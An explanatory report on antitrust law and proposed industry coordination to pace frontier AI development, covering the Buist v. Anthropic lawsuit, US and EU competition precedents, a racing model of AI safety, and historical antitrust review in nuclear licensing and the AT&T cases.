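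His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this even if the others did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The second step worries competition lawyers. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the government mediate the companies' talks or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

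Altman then went further than Amodei, welcoming the idea of federal safety rules but saying OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve competing products more slowly, so that subscribers get less for their money. They seek triple damages, a court order ending the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

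The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of executives' public statements and press reports. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake or object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies governed its safety.

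The case was less than three months old in early December 2026, and competition cases rarely get a first ruling that quickly. The ChatGPT subscribers who sued Microsoft waited 11 months for theirs.

### Was there an agreement?

Competitors may legally copy each other's delays, just as they may copy each other's prices, as long as they have not agreed to do so. In *Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled that to bring a case, a plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough.

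But an agreement does not have to be secret or in writing. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make other cinemas charge at least 25 cents for major films. Each letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that its competitors had received the same request. The distributors then did most of what he asked, and the Supreme Court held that they had conspired, although nobody proved that they had discussed it with each other. The subscribers can compare Amodei's essay to that letter.

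The comparison is imperfect because the distributors acted on the letter, while the AI executives had so far mainly expressed approval of an essay, which is not a promise to delay a product. Amodei also described the second step as needing the government's help, which suggests he did not think the companies had already taken it.

Lehane's confirmation is better evidence because it shows that competitors had been talking privately, though they might have been discussing how to test models or report incidents. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis that Hetzscholdt had ChatGPT write, reports that the subscribers also allege a working group dating from July. The analysis describes the evidence against SpaceXAI as weaker, and Lehane did not name that company as a participant in the talks.

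The subscribers' claims against the other three probably have a reasonable chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. The subscribers could then demand internal messages and records of the talks, which would matter much more than the public statements. A message proposing that two companies delay their next models by three months would be very damaging. Notes on a shared test for dangerous behaviour would help the defence.

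### Slower improvement as a restriction of output

The AI companies are accused of limiting how quickly their products get better, whereas most cartels raise prices or limit how much their members sell. The effect on customers can be similar, because someone paying $20 a month gets a worse model for the same money.

The closest American precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department sued four carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The case ended that year in a settlement that prohibited such an agreement, so no court decided whether the carmakers had broken the law. But the department thought that competitors could not legally agree to hold back a technology, even if they still competed on sales.

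The AI companies could reply that a slowdown might increase output, in the ordinary sense of quantity. Training and serving customers both require chips, so a company that trains less can serve more people, perhaps at a lower price. That is a fair point, but it does not help a subscriber who mainly wants a better model.

A court would also have to choose how to judge the agreement. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, such as price-fixing, because experience has shown that they almost never help competition. They examine most others under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, usually by proving that the companies have market power. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved them.

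The result might depend on what the companies agreed to do. A promise not to release any model more than 10 per cent better than the last would look like an ordinary cartel, and a court might condemn it outright. A court would almost certainly give a common test for whether a model can evade human control a fuller examination, under the rule of reason, even if the test delayed some releases. Judges have little experience of agreements to slow AI, so they would probably use the rule of reason in a doubtful case too.

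### Whether safety is a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price. Clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that engineers who underbid each other would cut corners, and that bridges and buildings might collapse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected that defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable".

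The Court saw that the engineers' argument would create an exception for dangerous products that covered much of the economy, since cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people if they are badly made. If competition in some industry is too dangerous, restricting it is up to Congress. The Court repeated the point in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it held that the social value of college sports did not entitle them to special treatment.

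This is the companies' most serious legal problem, because the essay's argument resembles the engineers'. Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could cause "a race to the bottom" in AI safety, and that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes sense as policy, since a company that slows down alone may lose its customers, but a judge following the 1978 decision would see it as an argument that competition produces the wrong result.

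The companies would do better to argue that their agreement improves competition. Customers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, so a common test might make them more willing to buy from an unfamiliar developer. The Court said in 1978 that professional rules that promote competition could be lawful. The companies' argument is much stronger for a shared test than for a limit on the speed of development, because a test gives customers information and lets each company improve its model as fast as it can while still passing.

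### What the subscribers have lost

To win damages, the subscribers must show that the agreement has already cost them money. They sued six days after the alleged acceptance, when the products they were using could hardly have changed. They would need an expert to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the agreement, and how much less the actual product was worth.

If subscribers could recover damages, the sums might be large. For example, if 10 million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month for a year, the loss would be $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. But Amodei expected that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan, and an expert who claims to know how much faster it would otherwise have been will face difficult questions.

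An order to stop is easier to obtain because a threatened loss is enough. The subscribers would still have to show that the threat was real, which depends on whether the companies agreed on anything. OpenAI may also try to send its own customers to arbitration under the terms of use that Microsoft could not rely on.

### The argument that rivalry is the danger

Competition law protects rivalry between developers, which might be a mistake if that rivalry makes AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

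Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of hostility between the teams. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*, and the leader chooses safety level *s*.

- If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
- If it cuts its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, it wins the race and can expect about *s* − *d*.
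- It therefore accepts defeat only if *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, and that is as much safety as the leader can afford.

With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead halves, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

The number of teams matters because the top teams' capabilities are usually closer when more teams compete. If capabilities fall at random along a scale, the average gap between the best two teams is a quarter of the scale with three teams and a sixth with five. The model therefore gives some support to capping the number of developers, and more direct support to an agreement that reduces hostility.

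It includes only one race with one winner, and no customer ever refuses an unsafe product, whereas real companies release models every few months and can lose business or staff over a bad one. Amodei himself thinks that rivalry can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in those practices.

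Another objection is that a company in the lead loses little if everyone slows down equally, because it stays in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Companies outside the agreement, including Chinese developers and many American ones, would not slow down. The leaders' advantage over them would shrink, and in the model a smaller lead means less safety once the race resumes. The leaders would then have good reason to ask the government to restrict the outsiders too. A voluntary slowdown could therefore create pressure for a licence, even if nobody involved wanted one at the start.

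With a cap already in force, three licensed developers could slow down together without losing domestic customers to a newcomer. This would make the slowdown more likely to work and leave customers with less protection from it.

### Who wants an exemption

The companies have not asked for quite the same thing. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain conversations, and Altman was willing to start without one. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A narrow waiver might let engineers at two companies compare safety tests, while a broad exemption might also let the companies agree on release dates.

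The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, had already made much the same charge as a personal opinion, adding that "everyone should be deeply suspicious", according to Godoy. President Trump dismissed calls to regulate AI as part of a "conspiracy". He also wondered why companies would ask for rules that might bankrupt them, which is a reasonable question to put to anyone who thinks they are only protecting their profits.

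The dispute began before the essay, in August, when Amodei exchanged posts with David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks compared an AI regulator to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would hold American companies back while China's went ahead. In what appears to be Amodei's reply, preserved by The Code, the writer says that Anthropic tries to support rules that favour smaller companies, such as California's safety law, which exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow only the very best models and leave alone those catching up.

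If the final rules look like that, this is a good answer to the charge that the companies are protecting themselves from competition, but it doesn't address the complaint of the subscribers, because they are buying the best models.

Opposition to an exemption does not follow party lines. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would support one for such powerful companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse" but still supports safety talks under a suitable structure. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in the year, before the September debate, other senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. The effort was linked to the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff.

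The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to antitrust experts of varied political views. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that the 1978 engineers' decision might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and that the agencies lacked the expertise to do it anyway.

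Trump took a different approach on 29 September, when he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists subjects including internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Each company can carry out such measures alone, so they pose little antitrust risk. If the companies went on to agree on the pace of development, the president's signature would not protect them, as the oil companies' case, *Socony-Vacuum*, shows.

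### Routes to lawful cooperation

The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Three of the main routes differ in how much protection they give:

| Route | What the companies get | Use for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter | A statement of whether the department intends to sue | Possible, but customers could still sue |
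| Standards body | Fuller examination by a court, and limited damages, for the body itself | Good for tests, poor for speed limits |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A defence in court, including against customers | Possible, if officials approve it |

To get a review letter, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department before they carry it out. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department told several drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments. Unlike the AI developers' plan to slow down, that plan was meant to increase production. A review letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. But to request one, the developers would have to write down exactly what they intend to do, which nobody outside the talks now knows.

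A standards body could publish a test for whether a model hides its intentions, and let each developer decide when to release a model that passes. Under a 2004 law, a standards body that notifies the government of its work is generally liable for only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if it breaks antitrust law, but its members do not get this protection. Members would also have to avoid packing meetings the way the steel conduit makers did.

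The Defense Production Act gives the strongest protection from antitrust liability and involves the most supervision. The government must determine that there is a threat to national defence or preparedness, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials take part in the meetings and keep records. The government used the act this way in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It could use it for AI without a new law, but an administration that accuses the companies of trying to shut out competitors seems unlikely to try.

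In his November essay, Amodei moved closer to asking for legislation by proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development. If Congress set the pace, the companies would be obeying a statute and would not need an agreement with each other. They are free to lobby together for such a statute.

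### The same agreement in Europe

European law allows some agreements that restrict competition. To qualify under Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the companies' agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, include only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. The companies have to judge for themselves whether it meets these conditions, and prove that it does if the Commission or a customer challenges them.

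In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient machines. The Commission counted the environmental benefit to society as well as customers' lower electricity bills, which makes European law more open than American law to an argument about safety. But a pact to slow frontier AI development would restrict the best products, while the washing-machine makers gave up their worst and could still compete to make the best machine on the market.

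A later case is less encouraging. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. The carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced harm. The AI companies would say they were holding back one that causes harm, and they might well satisfy the first condition on that basis. Proving that a slowdown is indispensable would be harder, because the Commission could ask why common tests or a law would not be enough. The companies would also struggle to show that substantial competition remained, because the only three licensed developers are all in the agreement.

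### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more specific proposal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The proposal carries more antitrust risk than the September essay because an agreed ceiling on product quality is close to what the *Buist* plaintiffs allege.

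OpenAI's suggested measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four on average (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies could use this single number to check that nobody was cheating, which would help them enforce a cartel as much as a safety agreement.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take more risks when they know more about each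 other's progress, so publishing the figures could make companies less careful. An agreement that everyone kept would remove that danger, but if it broke down, each company would know exactly how close its competitors were.

Companies behind the leaders do better under a limit on the level a model reaches than under a limit on how fast it improves. Suppose developer A scores 100 on some measure of ability and developer D scores 60. If nobody may exceed 110 for a year, A soon has to stop and D can catch up. If each company may improve by only 10 points a year, D stays 40 points behind for as long as the agreement lasts. OpenAI's proposal would limit the level.

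D's advantage would be smaller if Kaplan is right about perplexity. A could stay under the limit and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, so D could match A's perplexity and still have a much worse product. D would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing the limit. If that requires $200 million of testing, A can spread the cost over far more customers. And if A and the other leaders decide what counts as adequate, D will need its competitors' approval to overtake them.

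## Antitrust review inside US nuclear power licences

American competition law usually deals with a company only after it has made a deal, reached an agreement or misused its power. But between 1970 and 2005, a company that wanted to build a nuclear power station had to go through a competition review as part of its licence application. The licensing agency, which was the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), judged both whether the plant was safe and whether it would harm competition. It could make the company share the plant with smaller competitors.

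### Why Congress wanted the review

The US government developed nuclear technology for weapons and at first kept it to itself. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, fear of the atom's destructive power overshadowed its commercial promise, as Attorney General Brownell recalled in *Atomic Energy and Free Enterprise* (1957). A new act in 1954 let private companies build reactors. Large electricity companies were best placed to do so, and Congress worried that they would turn taxpayer-funded research into a lasting advantage. An NRC appeal board later described this concern in its decision *In the Matter of Alabama Power Company* (1981), writing that an industry that began as a government monopoly "should not be permitted to develop into a private monopoly" through licensing.

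The likely losers were towns and rural cooperatives that ran their own electricity networks. Many bought power from a large company that also competed with them for customers. Congress expected nuclear power to be cheap, but a small town could not afford a reactor.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 provided for antitrust advice on commercial reactors, but the Atomic Energy Commission licensed the early plants as research projects, which did not require it. Congress closed this gap in 1970 by amending section 105 of the act.

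### How the review worked

Under section 105, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the review had four steps:

1. A company applied to build a plant, and the commission sent a copy of the application to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general had up to 180 days to give advice, with reasons, which the commission then published.
3. If the attorney general saw a possible problem and recommended a hearing, the Justice Department could take part in it. Competitors could ask to join too.
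4. The commission decided whether the licensed activities would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". If they would, it could refuse the licence or attach conditions, after considering other public interests such as the area's need for power.

This test was easier to meet than the standard under ordinary antitrust law. The congressional committee responsible for the amendment wanted the commission to act on a "reasonable probability" of conflict with the antitrust laws or with the policies clearly underlying them. The commission therefore did not have to prove that the company had broken the law or would break it.

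The act also forbids licences that would be "inimical to the common defense and security", so a company had to satisfy both a security test and a competition test. Under section 105, nothing in the act exempts anyone from ordinary antitrust law. A licensed utility therefore could not claim the kind of immunity that the investment banks won in *Credit Suisse*.

### Alabama Power and the Farley plant

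Alabama Power supplied electricity to all but the northernmost part of Alabama. In 1969 it applied to build the Farley nuclear plant. By the time of the hearing, the company had more than 6,000 megawatts of generating capacity. Its competitor, the Alabama Electric Cooperative, had 137, and an association of 12 towns had none. Both wanted access to Farley.

In 1977 the NRC's licensing board found that Alabama Power had acted anticompetitively in five ways. For example, it had threatened to stop supplying the cooperative if the cooperative won Fort Rucker, an army base, as a customer, and it had refused to connect their networks on fair terms. The board ordered Alabama Power to sell the cooperative some of Farley's output.

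Everyone appealed, and in 1981 the appeal board ordered Alabama Power to offer the cooperative a share of the plant. Ownership was worth more to the cooperative because a buyer of the plant's output pays for the owner's financing and profit, while a part-owner arranges its own financing. The cooperative could get cheap loans, so the appeal board found that ownership would save it about 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Denton's *Director's Decision Under 10 C.F.R. 2.206* (1986). The towns got no share, but Alabama Power had to transmit power they bought or generated elsewhere.

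Alabama Power argued in court that the review should cover only the effects of the new plant, not the company's conduct years earlier. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. In *Alabama Power Company v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982), Judge Fay reasoned that the word "create" required the commission to consider the future, and that "maintain" required it to consider the present and the past. He accepted that the commission might impose conditions to prevent conduct that would never have broken the law. He called the forced sale of an ownership share "indeed extreme" but upheld it. The share would be 4 to 6 per cent and give the cooperative no say in the plant's daily operation.

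The plant went ahead during the dispute, as a chronology circulated by the NRC's general counsel, Plaine (1983), and later records show:

| Date | The plant | The antitrust review |
|---|---|---|
| October 1969 | Alabama Power applies | |
| August 1971 | | Attorney general recommends a hearing |
| August 1972 | Construction permit, subject to the review | |
| December 1974 | | Hearing begins |
| June 1977 | | Board orders a sale of output |
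| December 1977 | First reactor starts commercial operation | |
| June 1981 | | Appeal board orders a sale of ownership |
| July 1981 | Second reactor starts commercial operation | |
| 1982 | | Appeals court upholds the order |
| June 1986 | | NRC finds that the company is violating it |

Letting construction proceed protected Alabama's electricity supply, but it also made the delay much more harmful to the cooperative than to Alabama Power, which had little reason to hurry.

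The appeal board had left the price of the share to negotiation. The Alabama Electric Cooperative (1984) complained to the NRC that Alabama Power wanted about twice the plant's cost as recorded in its own books. The price included an "entitlement fee", worth $170 million for the whole plant, and compensation for a fall in the parent company's share price. Alabama Power argued that it would have to replace the capacity it sold at a much higher cost, which its other customers would pay. The cooperative replied that the company had plenty of spare capacity. Alabama Power also asked the NRC to clarify the condition before enforcing it, saying this would lead to a sale sooner.

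Denton, the NRC official who decided the complaint two years later, agreed with the cooperative on 11 of its 14 points and issued a notice of violation. The cooperative had wanted him to suspend the plant's licences or impose a fine, but he did neither.

The cooperative does not seem to have obtained a share of Farley. The NRC's *Renewed Facility Operating License No. NPF-8*, for the plant's second reactor, names only Alabama Power and Southern Nuclear, which operates the plant for it. The cooperative later owned about 8 per cent of two coal-fired units at another Alabama Power plant, so the two companies could share a power station when they agreed on terms.

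### Cleveland and the Ohio reactors

The case over the Davis-Besse and Perry plants in Ohio was more about power lines. Five utilities in Ohio and western Pennsylvania planned their plants together and avoided competing with each other. Each controlled at least 94 per cent of the generating capacity and transmission lines in its territory. The city of Cleveland ran a competing electricity system that traditionally charged less than the local private company but was less reliable.

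A small power system, such as a city with two generators, needs backup power from a connected network in case one generator fails. The five utilities shared backup power with each other but refused it to competitors. They also refused to carry power from outside suppliers to those competitors, who could not build lines of their own.

The commission ordered the utilities to connect with their competitors, carry power for them, share reserves and give them access to power from the nuclear plants. It also made the utilities open their group to competitors in the area. In July 1971, Cleveland had asked for a hearing, but it did not begin until December 1975, according to an earlier ruling in the case (Salzman, 1976). The appeal board settled the conditions in 1979.

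Almost a decade later, three of the utilities asked the NRC to suspend the conditions. Nuclear power had turned out to be expensive, and they argued that a plant with high costs could not give its owner an advantage because customers get the same electricity from any source. A federal appeals court ruled against them in *City of Cleveland v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1995). Judge Wald pointed out that the reactors also added capacity, reliability and new transmission lines, which could strengthen the utilities' dominance in the region. They had been dominant there before the reactors, even though their power cost more than their competitors'.

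Congress was wrong about the cost of nuclear power, but the licence conditions could still be useful because they covered transmission lines as well as reactors. Legislators writing a law on AI licences could easily misjudge which part of the business will matter most, so it would be safer to let the authority set conditions on computing power and distribution as well as on models.

### Conditions and enforcement

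By 1981 only three cases had gone through a full hearing and appeal. The first, over Consumers Power's Midland plant in Michigan, ended in a settlement in 1980, and the company later abandoned the unfinished reactors. Many more utilities had antitrust conditions in their licences, some of which were negotiated. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan on Transfer and Amendment of Antitrust License Conditions* counted conditions in about a quarter of operating licences in 2007, which would be around 26 of the country's 104 reactors. These figures do not show whether customers paid less.

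The NRC enforced some licence conditions. In 1979 it ordered Cleveland's private electricity company to file specific terms for carrying other utilities' power (NRC 1979). In May 1980 it found that Mississippi Power & Light was violating its conditions on transmission, wholesale power and ownership of the Grand Gulf plant. According to the NRC staff, the company later changed its policies and came close to a settlement.

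The NRC's strongest penalty was revoking a licence, but its staff warned that this might be the wrong remedy because of the effect on electricity supply. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a model that hospitals and banks used every day, and would probably have to rely on fines and specific orders.

The review also happened only once, near the start of a plant's life. A court ruled in 1993 that the NRC did not have to repeat the review when renewing a licence, according to ELR's *American Pub. Power Ass'n v. NRC* (1993). In 1999 the NRC decided it had no power to repeat it when an operating plant changed hands. A utility that became dominant later would therefore not have faced a new review. This would be a bigger gap in AI, where a developer could be small when it got its licence and dominant two years later.

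### The repeal in 2005

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 ended the review for applications filed from 8 August that year but left existing licence conditions in force. The NRC had supported repeal for at least eight years (NRC 1997). The act does not give a reason, but one likely reason is that federal rules had required utilities since 1996 to open their transmission lines to competitors on equal terms, whether or not they owned a reactor. Congress also wanted new reactors, which the same act subsidised, and a review that could last a decade might have deterred investors.

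Critics could fairly say that the review duplicated ordinary antitrust law. In 1973 the Supreme Court had ordered Otter Tail to carry its competitors' power in a case that involved no nuclear licence. The Justice Department and the FTC already had antitrust expertise, while the NRC's staff wrote that the commission was "not a principal antitrust enforcement agency".

But the review could do things that ordinary antitrust law could not. The attorney general had to look at every application, even if nobody had complained, and the commission could act before anyone had broken the law. Alabama Power's failure to offer the cooperative a share of a new plant counted against it. An American court would probably not treat that as monopolisation, especially after *Trinko*, because Alabama Power had never sold such shares to anyone.

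The duplication argument is therefore fairly convincing for transmission lines, where general rules eventually worked better, but weak for ownership shares. It is also weaker for AI, because no general rule requires developers to supply their competitors.

### Can a model be shared like electricity?

Proposals to copy this system for AI depend on whether a developer can share a model as safely as a utility can share a reactor. A 5 per cent share of Farley's first reactor, which was designed to produce 860 megawatts, would have given the cooperative 43 megawatts, metered and delivered over power lines. Alabama Power would still have run the reactor, and the cooperative would never have handled any uranium.

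Developers already sell access to their models in much the same way. A customer sends requests over the internet and pays by the amount of text, while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. A licence could require a developer to reserve 5 per cent of its computing capacity for companies whose products compete with its own, and to charge them what it costs to run the model.

The comparison is weaker on security because criminals can misuse a model, whereas electricity from a reactor is no more dangerous than electricity from a dam. A developer could therefore refuse to supply a competitor for the reason A gave when it cut off Northgate, and the licensing authority would have to decide which customers were safe to supply.

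Sharing access to a model can also give away some of its abilities, because customers can train their own models on its answers, whereas nobody can learn to build a reactor by using its electricity. Training on a model's answers would help competition among smaller models, but officials might see it as a way around the licence.

Quality is also harder to police, because a developer could give its own products a newer model or faster answers, whereas Alabama Power could not have kept a better kind of electricity for itself. A developer could also learn about a competitor's plans from the requests it receives. A sharing condition would need to cover all of this. It would also need to cover the developer's future models, because a frontier model may be out of date within a year, whereas Farley was still running decades after the dispute.

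Nuclear licensing also did not cap the number of plants. The 1954 act provided for non-exclusive licences, and any company that met the requirements could apply. A utility without a reactor could still burn coal, or buy power elsewhere if someone would transmit it. A company without a frontier licence could not lawfully make a substitute, so it would need a sharing condition more than the cooperative did. It might also find it harder to agree on a fair price. Alabama Power and the cooperative could refer to the accounts for building one plant, while a developer could argue that the cost of its model included years of research and many failed experiments.

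## AT&T and United Launch Alliance: antitrust against firms the military needed

The companies in the nuclear cases mostly served towns and households. A licensed AI developer might also supply the armed forces, which could then object to any remedy that disrupted their supplier. The US Defense Department has raised such objections since the 1950s. It helped the telephone company AT&T avoid a break-up in 1956 but could not prevent one in the 1980s. In 2006 it persuaded the FTC to let the only two companies that launched the government's larger satellites combine their rocket businesses as United Launch Alliance.

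### The 1949 suit and the Defense Department's letter

In the 1940s AT&T ran the long-distance telephone network and most local telephone companies. It also owned an equipment maker, Western Electric, and a research arm, Bell Laboratories, whose scientists invented the transistor in 1947. The local companies bought most of their equipment from Western Electric, so other manufacturers had few customers. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T under the Sherman Act, seeking to make it sell Western Electric and license its patents to everyone on equal terms.

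Western Electric was also a military contractor that built missile systems and ran the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. Judge Greene's *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983), which approved AT&T's later break-up, draws on a congressional investigation to describe how the company used that connection. In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Laboratories asked the defense secretary to help get the case suspended until the war ended. The attorney general refused.

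AT&T did better under President Eisenhower. In June 1953 its general counsel met the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, at a conference in West Virginia. According to the counsel, Brownell thought "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". Soon afterwards Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Brownell a letter, written by AT&T, warning that losing Western Electric would break up an organisation on which critical defence projects depended. The concern may still have been real, given the work at Sandia, but nobody independent seems to have checked it.

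The government had other reasons besides the letter for giving way. According to History of Computer Communications, an online history, Justice Department officials had already hinted in 1953 that they would give up the separation if AT&T offered something that kept them from looking soft on monopolies. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulated AT&T, also told the department that it thought the separation was unnecessary.

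Under the settlement of January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except regulated communications. It also had to license its patents to anyone who asked, free of charge for existing patents and for a reasonable royalty for later ones.

### What the free patents achieved

The settlement opened 7,820 patents, about 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. More than half had nothing to do with telephones, partly because of Bell's research during the Second World War.

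To measure the effect, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) matched Bell's patents with other companies' patents that were of the same age, covered the same kind of technology and had been equally influential before the lawsuit. It then counted how many later patents cited each group, since inventors normally cite the earlier patents they build on. If both groups had been gaining 100 citations a year, and Bell's rose to 117 after the settlement while the others stayed at 100, the paper would attribute a 17 per cent rise to the free licences.

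That was the estimate in an earlier version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), which found that young and small companies accounted for most of the rise. The 2020 version reports that the increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. This is probably because AT&T's local companies kept buying from Western Electric, so a company with free use of Bell's telephone patents still had hardly anyone to sell telephones to.

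Citations are an imperfect measure, since a company can patent an idea and never sell a product. Besides freeing the patents, the settlement kept AT&T out of other industries, so small companies may have invested more because they no longer feared it as a competitor. But neither problem explains why there was no similar gain in telecommunications, which is the more important result for AI. If a state opened a licensed developer's technology to everyone, the gains would probably come in markets that don't require a licence. Companies without one could use the technology to design drugs, for example, but not to train a competing frontier model.

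### Why the break-up went ahead in 1982

In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, this time to separate it from its local telephone companies as well as Western Electric. The department argued that AT&T used its control of local lines to hold back other equipment makers and long-distance companies such as MCI.

Some of the evidence concerned AT&T's argument that its network needed protection from other companies' telephone equipment. AT&T let customers connect such equipment only through a protective device that it supplied. Some experts, including a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, agreed that the network needed this protection, but AT&T did not require the device for identical equipment that it sold itself. When the regulator replaced the device requirement with a certification system for equipment, the network kept working, and AT&T could not prove at trial that the change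 had done any harm. A court could make the same comparison if a licensed developer cited security as its reason for restricting a competitor's product.

The trial began in January 1981, days before President Reagan took office. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, opposed the case. A Defense Department study argued that the military needed a single company to plan and run the national network, and that separating local from long-distance service would cause substantial harm. AT&T offered the study as evidence.

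Judge Harold Greene held a hearing on where the study had come from. Greene (1981) found in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* that the department had relied on AT&T "almost entirely" for the technical parts, and that nobody who prepared them seemed to have the skills to check the data. Officials had not sought the views of any telecommunications company that favoured a break-up, and AT&T was the only company they allowed to comment on the draft. Greene still admitted the study, because the department had held the same opinion since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent one.

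A task force that included the Defense and Commerce departments recommended that Reagan order the Justice Department to drop its case against AT&T, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. The decision fell instead to William Baxter, the new head of the department's antitrust division. History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement* reports that his two superiors had withdrawn from the case because of conflicts of interest. Baxter continued the case because he feared that AT&T would use profits from its local monopoly to undercut competitors in other markets. The Federal Judicial Center says the attorney general supported him, mainly out of resentment at other departments' interference.

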